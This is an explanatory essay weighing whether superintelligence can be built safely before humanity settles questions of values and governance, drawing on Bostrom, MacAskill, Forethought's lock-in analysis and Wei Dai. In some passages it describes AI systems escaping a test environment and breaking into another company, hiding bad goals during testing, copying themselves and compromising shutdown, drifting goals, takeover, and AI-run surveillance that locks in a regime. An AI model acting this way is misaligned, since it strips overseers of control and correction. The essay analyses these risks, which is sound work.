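# Whether any builder could safely create superintelligence before humanity understands values and governance well enough

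## The claim, its premises and where it came from

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at practically all cognitive tasks, including science, strategy and persuasion. No publicly known system meets that description yet, though several leading AI companies have said they intend to build one. Most public worry about these plans is about losing control of the machines. A smaller number of writers argue that even an obedient superintelligence would be unsafe today, whoever built it, because no government, company or individual knows well enough what such a system should be for, or how to hold the people directing it to account. Most of them conclude that humanity should wait until it knows more.

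### The terms

The definition above sets a high bar, close to the one in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018), which describes machines "greatly outstripping the cognitive capacities of humans". Lawmakers have used lower or different thresholds. In Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an American bill of 2026, a system qualifies if it matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. The high bar matters for what follows because a machine that equalled competent people at many jobs might upend the labour market, but it is much less obvious that it could determine the future of civilisation.

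The builder is the individual, company, government or group of states that creates and first directs the system. Any builder faces three questions. The control question is how to make a superintelligence reliably do what its builder intends. Researchers call work on this question alignment. The value question is what people ought to use a controllable superintelligence for, given moral disagreement and doubt. The governance question is who may direct it, by what procedure, and what could check or remove them. Governance here includes, as it does for Bostrom and his co-authors, the norms and arrangements that come from technology firms, investors and campaigning organisations as well as from governments.

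Control, values and governance are separate problems, as they would be on a car journey. If the car goes wherever the driver steers it, the control problem is solved. The driver may still have no idea which town is worth driving to, and the passengers may have no way to object to the route or take the keys. A mechanic can't fix either problem. Solving one of these doesn't solve the other, because a driver who knows a good destination can ignore the passengers, and passengers who vote on every turn can still choose a dangerous route. A driver on the wrong road can usually turn round, but the case for waiting rests on the fear that people could not do the same after a bad start with a superintelligence.

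"Safe" here means an acceptably low chance of an outcome that is both very bad and hard to undo. That excludes outcomes such as a stock-market crash, which economies recover from, or a permanent change to the calendar, which would hurt hardly anyone. In *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, a supporter of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, a public call for a conditional ban, put the tolerable risk at "Not zero, but far lower than it is now or will be soon". If the acceptable risk is 1%, a builder with a 5% chance of causing such an outcome is unsafe, even though disaster is unlikely.

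Building also differs from deploying. Building a system means training it until it has its abilities, and deploying it means putting it to work with access to people, money, networks or machines. The draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* from the British campaign group ControlAI has one offence for developing a superintelligence and another for deploying or operating it. There would still be risks if a builder created a superintelligence and left it switched off for fifty years while studying moral philosophy. AI systems can do harm before anyone deploys them. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, recounts in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* how OpenAI systems under test got out of their test environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. A builder with a finished superintelligence would also already hold the power it gives, so everyone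 else would have to trust the builder to wait and to keep the system secure.

### The argument

Set out in steps, the case runs as follows.

1. A superintelligence could reshape civilisation in ways that are hard to reverse.
2. Using one safely takes answers to the value and governance questions as well as to the control question.
3. Humanity does not have those answers.
4. No builder has what humanity lacks.

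*First conclusion: no builder can safely create a superintelligence now.*

5. Waiting can supply the answers.
6. The price of waiting is tolerable.

*Second conclusion: humanity should wait.*

Several of these premises are easy to read too strongly. An "answer" in premise 2 could be a dependable way of avoiding the worst mistakes, rather than a finished moral theory or a perfect constitution. How much is needed to avoid those mistakes is one of the main points in dispute. Premise 4 is consistent with some builders being far more dangerous than others, so long as even the safest exceeds the acceptable level of risk.

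Premises 3 and 4 are also ambiguous. "Humanity lacks the answers" could mean that nobody knows them or that people do not agree on them. If nobody knows them, premise 4 follows directly. If people only disagree, some builder might happen to be right about values. A defender of the argument can reply that outsiders could not tell this builder from one who is confident but wrong, and that being right about values would not make the builder accountable. But the first point is only about what others could verify, so the builder's project might still turn out well.

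Premises 2 and 3 concern using a superintelligence, while the first conclusion concerns creating one. The argument therefore also assumes that whoever builds a superintelligence will use it, or lose it to someone who will, before humanity understands values and governance well enough. Commercial and military pressure make this assumption about behaviour plausible, but a builder that could credibly commit to not using its superintelligence before then would weaken the argument.

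The first conclusion can be true while the second is false. An operation that kills one patient in ten is not safe by ordinary standards. But if four in ten such patients die without it, and no better treatment is coming, a surgeon who refuses to operate "until it is safe" makes things worse. The same could hold for superintelligence. Waiting might teach humanity very little about values or institutions, in which case premise 5 fails and the risk is the same at the end of the wait as at the start. Or the delay might do too much harm, through deaths from diseases that a superintelligence could have cured or through exposure to other catastrophes, in which case premise 6 fails. Premise 6 is also weaker if only the careful builders wait and a careless one builds superintelligence first. In all these cases it is still true that no builder is safe, but because the alternatives are also poor, that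 fact doesn't settle which option to take.

The second conclusion can also hold without premises 2 to 4. Someone who thinks the value question is easy and completely trusts a particular government may still want to wait because nobody can yet control a superintelligence.

### Where the idea came from

The best-known early statement comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares humanity before an intelligence explosion (a runaway process in which AI systems build better AI systems) to "small children playing with a bomb". The New Yorker's profile *The Philosopher of Doomsday* helped to spread the line. Bostrom saw the danger in the mismatch between the power of the plaything and the immaturity of the people holding it, and he expected humanity to stay unready for a long time. Much of the book is about control, but the image covers more than faulty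 machinery, because a child can mishandle a bomb that works as designed. Chace's *Book review* quotes the passage in which Bostrom says that sensible children would put the bomb down gently and back out of the room. Bostrom was not optimistic that this would happen, because there are many children, each with a separate trigger, and no adult in sight. The image therefore supports the view that humanity should stop much better than the view that it will.

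Bostrom had already argued for putting safety ahead of speed in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). On many theories of value, he wrote, even a small cut in existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's entire future, has enormous expected value. If the future could hold a vast number of good lives, a delay of some decades loses a tiny part of that value, while a catastrophe loses nearly all of it. From this he drew a rule of thumb, maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome. The rule relies on the impersonal view, on which the good of possible future people also counts, whoever they turn out to be. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn later gave weight to the case for speed, noting that people who care about their own survival, or their families', may want superintelligence soon enough to benefit from it.

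Two other philosophers, Toby Ord in *The Precipice* (2020) and William MacAskill in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), added the idea that humanity should reflect before it commits itself. Ord wanted the world first to reduce the risk of catastrophe, then to take its time working out what is worth doing, in a period he and MacAskill call the long reflection. MacAskill worried about lock-in, in which a state of the world, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes practically impossible to change for a very long time. He thought advanced AI could cause lock-in, even in the service of values that most people now hold. Both books give a reason to regard present moral opinion as unfinished, and so to think that time might improve it, though neither is mainly a case against building superintelligence.

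Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, turned the advice to wait into a demand for an international ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They did not intend the ban to be permanent, and in the book's online supplement, *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they write that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter minds. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they add that people are "radically ill-equipped today" to choose the seeds of the long-term future, and that permanently freezing twenty-first-century values would be dystopian. These statements come close to premise 3, but the case for a ban does not depend on them.

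The idea reached the House of Lords on 29 January 2026, in a debate on an international moratorium. According to Hansard (2026), the official record, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened by quoting Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who doubted whether human systems "possess the maturity to wield" the power about to reach them. As a precedent for settling a moral question early, Lord Hunt cited the Warnock committee, which advised Britain on embryo research. It proposed a fourteen-day limit on experiments when, by his account, scientists could keep an embryo alive for only two days. The precedent is encouraging for premise 5, but it was an easy case because Parliament could revise the limit if the committee had judged badly.

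Bills followed in September. Sobel introduced one to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in Britain. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back it, but the government declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The ban it proposes would be permanent, which goes further than an argument for waiting can justify.

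### What the value and governance premises add

Many people who want a halt base their case on control alone. "Control is the key issue", Baroness Neville-Jones told the Lords. Sobel argues that nobody would control a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods, so it would endanger the country that built it as much as any other. The other two questions also come up, usually alongside control. Lord Strasburger feared that a small group might use a superintelligence to concentrate power, or that states or corporations might lock in a repressive regime for generations. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* complained mainly that no one could "understand, predict, or reliably control" the newest systems, but also objected to leaving such decisions to unelected technology leaders. Senator Sanders's office (2026) copied the line about unelected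 leaders into a draft bill on data centres.

A little arithmetic helps to show when the additions matter. Let *c* be the chance that control works. Let *u* be the chance that, with control working, the people in charge avoid any outcome that is very bad and hard to undo. If every loss of control counts as such an outcome, then

risk = 1 − (*c* × *u*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *c* is 5 per cent. Raising *u* from 50 to 100 per cent then lowers the risk only from 97.5 to 95 per cent, so progress in moral philosophy would make little difference. If engineers raise *c* to 99 per cent and *u* is 80 per cent, the risk is still about 21 per cent, nearly all of it from people using an obedient machine badly. Better engineering could then lower the risk by less than one more percentage point.

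Yudkowsky and Soares believe the world is in the first situation. In *Aligned to whom?*, another page of their supplement, they call the value question moot for now because nobody can get any particular goal into an AI. They also call it a trap, because debating how to use a superintelligence encourages governments to see it as a prize and race for it. This has some force as advice about what to tell heads of state, but it is not evidence against premises 2 to 4, and it depends on *c* staying low while companies work to raise it. A ban justified only by the control problem would lose its justification once someone solved that problem.

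The governance premise is different, because an obedient superintelligence is what a would-be tyrant needs. *The perpetual technological cage*, an online essay on what could follow if the laboratories solve control, warns that the United States or China could limit the technological progress of everyone outside their borders forever. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has both worries. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he says he expects an AI takeover by default. He also wants democratic processes to decide what values superintelligent systems should have, since a handful of them would effectively control everything.

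A sceptic can answer that humanity introduced printing, electricity and antibiotics without ever having agreed answers about values or power. If that ignorance did not make those inventions too dangerous to build, premises 2 and 3 are not enough to show that superintelligence is. The argument therefore also depends on premise 1. People who misused earlier technologies could generally see the damage and change course, and the argument requires that they might not get that chance with a superintelligence.

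## Why a first mistake might be permanent

The plausibility of premise 1 depends on what goes wrong after a bad start with a superintelligence and what would stop people from fixing it.

### Extinction, loss of control and bad government

Discussions of irreversible catastrophe often conflate three outcomes. Humanity could die out. AI systems could take control from humanity and never give it back. Or people could stay in charge and use obedient AI systems to impose bad or mediocre values more or less forever.

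Human extinction would last by itself, whereas a takeover or a bad government lasts only if something keeps preventing change. Even extinction might not leave the world empty of civilisation. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if most other mammals survived. A world run by AI systems would probably not be empty either. He points out that calling such a world a long-term disaster means judging an AI civilisation to be worse than a human one, and human-run futures may also differ enormously in value from one another.

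Humanity could lose control gradually, without a dramatic takeover. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a process in which officials react to whatever AI-run media make prominent, and the people who plan for distant risks leave. In its model, once the ability of human institutions to govern falls below a threshold, nobody rebuilds it, because the money would get better results if spent on AI systems. The model describes what might happen and doesn't estimate where the threshold lies, but it shows how a long series of small, sensible decisions could lead to an outcome nobody would have chosen.

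Permanent bad government under human control is the outcome that matters most for the questions about values and governance, because it can happen without a tyrant and even when the machines work exactly as their builder intends. MacAskill recalls Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, it could stop once people can choose the values of their successors, whether those are AI systems or children. A European government of 1700 with that power might have protected slavery forever, and most of its supporters would have thought they were preserving decency. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that even a future of great abundance could fall far short of what was possible, because only a narrow range of futures is truly good.

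### How a regime could last

The most detailed account of lock-in is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. They start with the reasons governments have fallen in the past: foreigners invaded, leaders aged and died, new technologies favoured new values, or their own people rebelled. They then ask whether a regime with AGI could remove each cause.

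To become permanent, a regime would first have to preserve its goals. Written constitutions and scriptures last for centuries, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. A regime could instead store an AI system that understands the regime's goals and can apply them to new cases. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

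Digital storage can also be made almost free of accidental error by keeping several copies and using the majority value for each bit (a single 0 or 1). If, for example, each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of flipping before the next check, the chance that the majority is wrong is about 0.03% with three copies and about 0.001% with five. This works only if the errors are independent, so the regime would keep its copies far enough apart that no single fire or earthquake could damage them all.

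An AI system that governs could change its mind even if its original version is stored perfectly, because it has to keep learning, and learning sometimes changes humans' values. Finnveden and colleagues accept that this could happen to AGI, and suggest having copies check one another. The regime could make a hard decision by starting up several fresh copies of the original system, giving each the evidence in a different order and comparing their verdicts. It could often reset the systems that do everyday work, and have less experienced copies supervise the ones that need long experience. If some argument kept changing the systems' minds, the regime could ban it. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy and technological progress altogether. These restrictions could preserve values that wouldn't withstand scrutiny, because nobody would be allowed to scrutinise them.

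The regime would then need to enforce its will without human help. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and officials who could refuse to obey, and many revolts have succeeded because the army stood aside. Bostrom and colleagues noted that automated security could let a regime survive without the support of elites or the public. Finnveden and his co-authors imagine one loyal AI system watching each person. They put the 2022 price of renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain at about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost nearly $90,000 per person a year, or some $700 trillion in total, which no economy could have paid. But they expect computing to become much cheaper and the world much richer, and a hundredfold fall in price would cut the total to $7 trillion. They also suspect that a regime could manage with far less, as long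 as it controlled the most destructive weapons and stopped anyone from leaving to found a rival in space.

Finally, the regime would need to be safe from outsiders. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because other countries defeated it. Outsiders can also undermine a regime by being better off. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and his co-authors cite, argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were richer and happier. A regime that dominated the whole world would face neither threat. MacAskill adds that several powers could settle into a permanent division of the world if technology made defending territory much easier than attacking it.

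None of this has to be in place at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure ten years in power, use those years to secure another twenty, and use the twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose, for illustration, that a government has a 10% chance of falling in every period. It has about a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, and it will almost certainly fall eventually. If its chance of falling instead halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, it has about an 81% chance of never falling. A regime could therefore pass the point of no return long before it looked permanent.

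### How solid the account is

Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in is feasible, but they say much less about how likely it is. They assume that someone has solved a fairly easy version of the control problem, in which the AI systems have about human ability and there is plenty of time for testing. Their strongest claims also assume that most of the world's economic and military power backs the regime. Perhaps hardly anyone would want to build something they could not later change themselves. Most people might also reach similar moral views after enough thought, in which case it would matter less who went first.

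Preventing drift is the least certain step. Finnveden and his co-authors know of no convincing objection to total stability, but they cannot rule out every source of change. Robin Hanson, an economist, is more sceptical in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of MacAskill's book. He notes that firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely and still change their values, and that software, which is also immortal in principle, "consistently rots". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes one way AI goals might change. A system that keeps finding some means useful, such as acquiring money, may come to pursue it for its own sake.

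*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a chain of guarantees in which each AI system refuses to help build a successor that lacks the same guarantee. The paper is about how the United States might reassure other countries that it won't use AI to dominate them. Steering a single system is already difficult, and making a guarantee hold across many generations of systems would presumably be harder. It would probably also mean suppressing people's ability to modify the goals of AI systems, an ability that many researchers regard as a basic protection against accidents.

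These doubts count heavily against the idea of a regime that lasts a billion years. Holden Karnofsky's argument that this century may be the most important in history relied on lock-in, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he listed lock-in among the argument's weak points and called his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". But the case for waiting doesn't depend on a regime lasting nearly that long. A cruel or stupid world government that lasted a thousand years would be a catastrophe by any ordinary standard, and nobody alive at the start could expect to see it end. Drift is not much comfort either, because if the goals of the machines that run a country wander away from those of its rulers, the rulers may lose power, but there is no particular reason why the public would get it back.

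For the same reason, showing that escape would remain possible in principle doesn't help much. Finnveden and his co-authors define lock-in as an event before which some important feature of the long-term future is seriously uncertain, and after which far fewer outcomes have any real chance. By this definition, a dictator who could give up power at any time but almost certainly never will has locked in his rule. That seems like the right test from the point of view of the people living under him.

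### Why irreversibility can make waiting worthwhile

Delaying an irreversible decision keeps a choice open, and economists call the worth of doing so option value. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the development of land that nobody could later restore. In the same year, Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk. They ignore the possibility that they will know more later, and they can use that knowledge only if the forest is still there.

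The same reasoning applies to a launch of superintelligence. The numbers here are purely an illustration. Suppose a launch has a 60% chance of being worth +100 and a 40% chance of being worth −100. The expected value of launching now is

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−100) = 20.

Now suppose that humanity can wait for one period at a cost of 5, find out which case holds, and launch only if the news is good. In the bad case it doesn't launch and gets 0, so the expected value of waiting is

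0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 − 5 = 55.

Waiting is much better than launching now because it removes the bad launches and keeps the good ones. Either of two changes would reverse that result. If people could undo a bad launch at a total loss of 10, launching now would be worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 = 56, slightly more than waiting. If nobody learned anything during the wait, humanity would face the same gamble afterward and lose 5 to the delay, so waiting would be worth only 15.

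| Assumptions | Launch now | Wait, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| A bad launch is permanent; waiting reveals the truth | 20 | 55 |
| People can undo a bad launch at a loss of 10; waiting reveals the truth | 56 | 55 |
| A bad launch is permanent; waiting teaches nothing | 20 | 15 |

The case for waiting therefore depends both on a mistake being irreversible and on our being able to learn more while we wait. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, makes the same point about environmental decisions: delay has no benefit if the ignorance can't be resolved.

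Neither condition has to hold perfectly. In the example, waiting is better than launching if undoing a bad launch would cost more than 12.5. It is also better if waiting has more than a one-in-eight chance of settling the matter, assuming humanity launches anyway if it doesn't. The example doesn't show whether a real wait would teach people that much about values and government.

An irreversible action can still be worth taking. Arrow and Fisher said that irreversibility lowers the expected benefits of acting, which people should then weigh against the costs in the usual way. If the chance of a good outcome were 95% instead of 60%, launching now and waiting would both be worth 90, and at any higher chance launching now would be worth more. Waiting can also do permanent damage, most obviously to people who die in the meantime. The OECD chapter discusses a similar conflict in climate policy,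 where spending money too early and allowing too much warming may both be impossible to undo.

### Correcting course at each step

Critics can object that nobody would launch a superintelligence all at once. Builders could release slightly stronger systems one after another, watching how each behaves and fixing its faults before releasing the next. If that works, humanity is in the case described in the second row of the table, where early mistakes are small and reversible, and going ahead is better than waiting.

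This deserves to be taken seriously because people may learn some things only by building. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish independent learning, where information arrives without development, from dependent learning, where only development can produce it. An oil company can't be sure what lies under the seabed off California until it drills an exploratory well. Dependent learning strengthens the case for some development, but Fisher and Hanemann thought it was less common than it looks. A country that wants to know whether the plants in a forest have medical uses should send biologists, because cutting the forest down would teach it nothing useful on the subject.

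Superintelligence seems to involve both kinds of learning. Researchers probably learn more about how AI systems fail by working with real ones than by speculating about them. It is much less clear that anyone has to build a superintelligence to learn how a constitution could restrain the people who direct it. Even where learning depends on development, Fisher and Hanemann add, the right amount of development depends on how much information each further step yields. If a few exploratory wells can answer the question, the need to learn justifies drilling only those few.

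Gradual deployment also needs time between the steps. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into one decade, in which the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision made in twenty-four hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. AI advisers might help, but people would still need time to understand the advice, and parliaments and courts would still have to meet.

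Finally, people must be able to undo a mistake. A manufacturer can recall a faulty car because the car doesn't resist. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a sufficiently capable AI system with the wrong goals might behave well during testing, then copy itself elsewhere or compromise the means of shutting it down before anyone found out. A system that obeys perfectly can be just as hard to withdraw if the people it obeys don't want to give it up.

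A gradual arrival helps, but gradual changes can still add up to one that can't be reversed. A country could automate its tax offices, then its police and then its army, with each stage working well and easy to reverse on its own. Once the army was automated, perhaps nobody outside the government could reverse any of it. The objection is strongest for the early, weaker systems, where mistakes do little damage and people can learn from them. It gets weaker as the systems approach superintelligence, and it gives little help in deciding when to stop.

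### Many powers in place of one

Hanson's main objection is that lock-in requires a single power to take over the world, and he doubts that one AI project could get so far ahead of the others. If many companies and countries had comparable systems, none could permanently impose its values on everyone. Rivals would punish mistakes, and people living under one system could see how others lived. Competition helped end several of the regimes that Finnveden and colleagues discuss, so Hanson's objection is a real reason to put the risk of a single permanent regime lower than their account of the mechanisms might suggest.

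But competition can have irreversible results of its own. Hanson himself describes how, in a stable world, competition without central direction could gradually select the values that spread best, which might not be values anybody would choose. Bostrom and colleagues worry that a superintelligence could discover a cheap and simple way to destroy humanity, which would make a world of many independent powers more dangerous than a world with only one. Competing powers might also make later agreement between them permanently impossible, for example by setting off in different directions to settle space.

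Hanson argues that an authority strong enough to enforce MacAskill's long reflection, and to limit competition between cultures while it lasted, could itself become the permanent power that waiting was meant to prevent. A world body able to stop superintelligence everywhere poses a similar risk. MacAskill had noticed a version of this problem. In what he called the lock-in paradox, people may have to fix some institutions in place to prevent a worse and more thorough lock-in. Waiting therefore has irreversible risks too, and they grow with the powers of whoever enforces it, though this doesn't refute the case for waiting.

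### Ordinary history

Another reply is that history is full of irreversible changes, and few people think humanity should have waited until it understood them. Empires destroyed languages, farmers drove species to extinction, and parents have always shaped children who never consented to their upbringing. On this view, irreversibility alone is not a reason to halt, because it would have ruled out much of what people have done.

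The reply is right that irreversibility alone proves little. Lock-in differs from other irreversible events because it removes the power to do better next time. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, began in 1209 and killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had vanished from Europe. That loss was permanent, but it didn't end religious dissent. Within a few centuries printing presses were spreading Protestantism across the continent, whereas a regime with the means that Finnveden and colleagues describe could have monitored every printer.

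Other sceptics draw the opposite lesson from history, that nothing lasts, and so expect the effects of any regime to fade. MacAskill answers by comparing history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but still comes to rest in one slot. The comparison shows that past turbulence doesn't guarantee future turbulence, but it doesn't show that history is becoming more stable. To believe that, one has to think AI could remove old causes of change, such as death, disloyal soldiers and foreign rivals.

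A person can doubt this and still accept premise 1, which says only that a bad start could be hard to reverse. How likely permanence must be to justify waiting depends on the loss from waiting. Suppose a bad launch in the earlier illustration could be either permanent, with a loss of 100, or reversible, with a loss of 10. If waiting reveals the truth at a loss of 5, it is the better choice when the chance of permanence is above about 3%. If the loss from waiting is 15, the chance has to be above about 31%. Someone who puts the chance at 10% should wait in the first case and launch in the second.

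## What it would mean to understand values well enough

Suppose engineers solve the control problem, and a builder has a superintelligence that reliably does what the builder intends. According to premise 2, the builder still needs to know what to ask for, and according to premise 3, nobody knows that yet. This can seem like a worry only for philosophers, because most people could write a decent list of requests in five minutes (cure cancer, end hunger, prevent wars, otherwise leave people alone), and nearly everyone else would agree to it.

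The list is fine but incomplete. Whoever directs a superintelligence would also face choices that nobody has had to make before, such as whether to create new kinds of minds and who should own the rest of the solar system. The list gives no guidance on these choices, including the choice to do nothing.

### What a builder would need to know

Understanding values involves at least four kinds of knowledge, and a builder could have some of them without the others. The most obvious is knowing what is good. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe three main accounts of what makes a life go well. Hedonists count only conscious experience, others add goods such as knowledge and friendship, and a third group counts getting what one wants. In ordinary life it hardly matters which account is right, because health, money and education usually help on all three. The choice matters much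 more once someone can design minds from scratch. If hedonism is true, it would be a great success to fill a planet with "happiness machines", which feel constant bliss but never learn anything or make a friend. If hedonism is false, doing so would waste the planet.

A builder who isn't sure which account is right also needs to know how to act under moral uncertainty. Moorhouse and MacAskill work through a case with three views about how value adds up. On one view there is no limit to how good or bad a future can be, so a small paradise counts for almost nothing beside billions of galaxies full of happy lives. Another view has a limit in both directions, and the last limits only the good. The builder can choose a cautious plan, with a 90% chance of a happy civilisation around one star, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. Or it can choose an ambitious plan, with a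 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If extinction counts as 0, the best future as 1 and the dystopia is as bad as possible, their numbers give these expected values:

| View of value | Cautious plan | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on good or bad | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Limits on both | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Limit on good only | 0.77 | −999 |

A simple average of the three views strongly favours the cautious plan, because the −999 outweighs all the other scores. But the average assumes that a score of 1 means the same amount of value on every view, and Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that this choice of scale is arbitrary. Under one alternative, the two plans score almost the same, and under another, the ambitious plan scores far higher. So a builder could be honest about its moral doubts and still not know which plan to choose.

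A builder would also need to know how to settle moral disagreements fairly. Moorhouse and MacAskill list what people with different moral views see as badly wrong with the world today. Opponents of abortion see more than 70 million wrongful deaths a year, over a hundred times the number of homicides. Cosmopolitans see millions of children dying of easily preventable diseases, and environmentalists see the destruction of species. Even if a builder knew which of these people were right, that wouldn't entitle it to overrule the rest. It would still need a procedure that the losers had reason to accept.

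The remaining kind of knowledge concerns how philosophical reasoning works and what makes an answer good, a subject philosophers call metaphilosophy. Mathematicians can disagree for decades about whether a conjecture is true, but they agree on what would count as a proof. Nobody has a comparable test for arguments about happiness machines, so if a superintelligence produced a brilliant case for building them, its owner would have no dependable way to check it.

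### The argument from philosophical difficulty

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, has pressed this problem for years. Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, starts from the claim that a good long-term future depends on getting many philosophical questions right, and that people find these questions hard. He then supposes that everything else about AI goes well, and looks for ways in which the answers could arrive in time. At first he saw three:

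1. People solve all the important philosophical problems in advance and program in the solutions.
2. People solve metaphilosophy and program that in, so that the AI can solve the other problems itself.
3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or runs simulations of humans to do the work.

Other people later suggested two more, which made him slightly more optimistic:

4. The world halts technological progress after AI but before anyone settles space, and spends thousands or millions of years on a long reflection.
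5. AI systems obey their users, and enough of those users care about philosophy. Their systems keep them safe, and secure them a fair share of the universe, until the problems are solved.

Dai concludes that something is likely to go wrong on every route. The first two need philosophers to finish before engineers do, and in *Wei Dai's Shortform* he guesses that metaphilosophy alone may take several decades. The third would presumably copy human faults along with human reasoning, and the fourth needs the whole world to cooperate. In a later post, *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he lists the human faults that worry him, including overconfidence about philosophy, status-seeking that passes for morality, and a weakness for flattery and plausible-sounding theories. Toby Ord replied that he was very sympathetic but not entirely convinced, partly because he wasn't sure how to make "humans are bad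 at philosophy" into a meaningful statement. His complaint is fair, because nobody has the correct answers against which to judge how well humans do philosophy.

The fifth route drew the most discussion. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought it might work, since people who care about philosophy would worry about their values drifting and would tell their systems to be careful. Dai replied that the systems could corrupt their users anyway, by design or by accident. A cautious system would keep asking its user what to do in unfamiliar situations, and enough strange questions might change the user. Shah answered that the user and the system could first work out a theory of such corruption and leave the dangerous questions until later.

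Dai gives no probabilities, and five difficult routes are better than one. If each had a 10% chance of success and they were independent, the chance that at least one would work would be about 41%. But they aren't independent, because the same human failings threaten several of them, so the real figure would probably be lower. A commenter, Shmi, said Dai was arguing from lack of imagination. Dai's answer, which seems right to me as far as it goes, is that finding only hard solutions after a long search is some evidence that the problem is hard.

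Shmi's better point was that people could perhaps handle AI adequately without settling the foundations of ethics. Soviet physicists rejected quantum electrodynamics for years because of a mathematical flaw, yet it became the most precise theory in physics, and by Shmi's account it is still mathematically inconsistent. Another commenter, William_S, argued more directly that solving philosophical problems fully might be very hard or impossible, but solving them well enough for a pretty good future might not be. Dai conceded "a significant chance" that humanity could get lucky in this way, but thought it unwise to rely on that. William_S then accepted that the value at stake justified putting more effort into philosophy, but not that a pretty good future was out of reach without that effort.

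That concession matters for premise 2. If "safe" means avoiding very bad outcomes that are hard to undo, a pretty good future counts as safe, even if philosophers would have wanted a better one.

### Good futures that fall short

Moorhouse and MacAskill give a reason to think the gap between "pretty good" and "best" could be enormous. They call a future mostly great if it has at least half the value of the best one humanity could feasibly achieve. They measure value by gambles, so a future is worth less than half as much as the best one if a coin toss between the best future and extinction is better than having that future for certain.

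They then describe a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody. War is over, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. Even this world might not be mostly great, because of mistakes its inhabitants would never notice. They might own digital minds, which could be wrong even if those minds enjoyed their work. They might have banned the most valuable experiences, much as most countries now ban recreational drugs. Their civilisation might also be far too small.

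Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate how one flaw could do so much damage by treating the value of a future as the product of several factors, each scored between 0 and 1. With five factors, a future that scores 0.9 on each is worth 0.59. A future that scores 1 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth is worth 0.1, although its average score is 0.82. If the scores are random and independent, the average future is worth about 0.03.

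The model illustrates the idea clearly but assumes much of it, because a single flaw would matter far less if the factors were added instead of multiplied. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore also go through the main types of moral theory. If value grows in proportion to the resources people put to good use, a superb civilisation that filled the Milky Way would still have only one 20-billionth of the possible value, since about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Theories that cap the value of good things avoid this problem, but many of them are extremely sensitive to bad things. Moorhouse and MacAskill find only a narrow group of theories on which a mostly great future is easy to reach, and they think those theories have other serious problems.

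None of this shows that humanity will miss the target. People might converge on the right values, or trade until most of them get most of what they care about. MacAskill discusses these possibilities elsewhere in *Better Futures* (2025). A future with only a tiny fraction of the best possible value also need not be miserable. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against picturing such futures as barren, since our own world with all the harm removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could.

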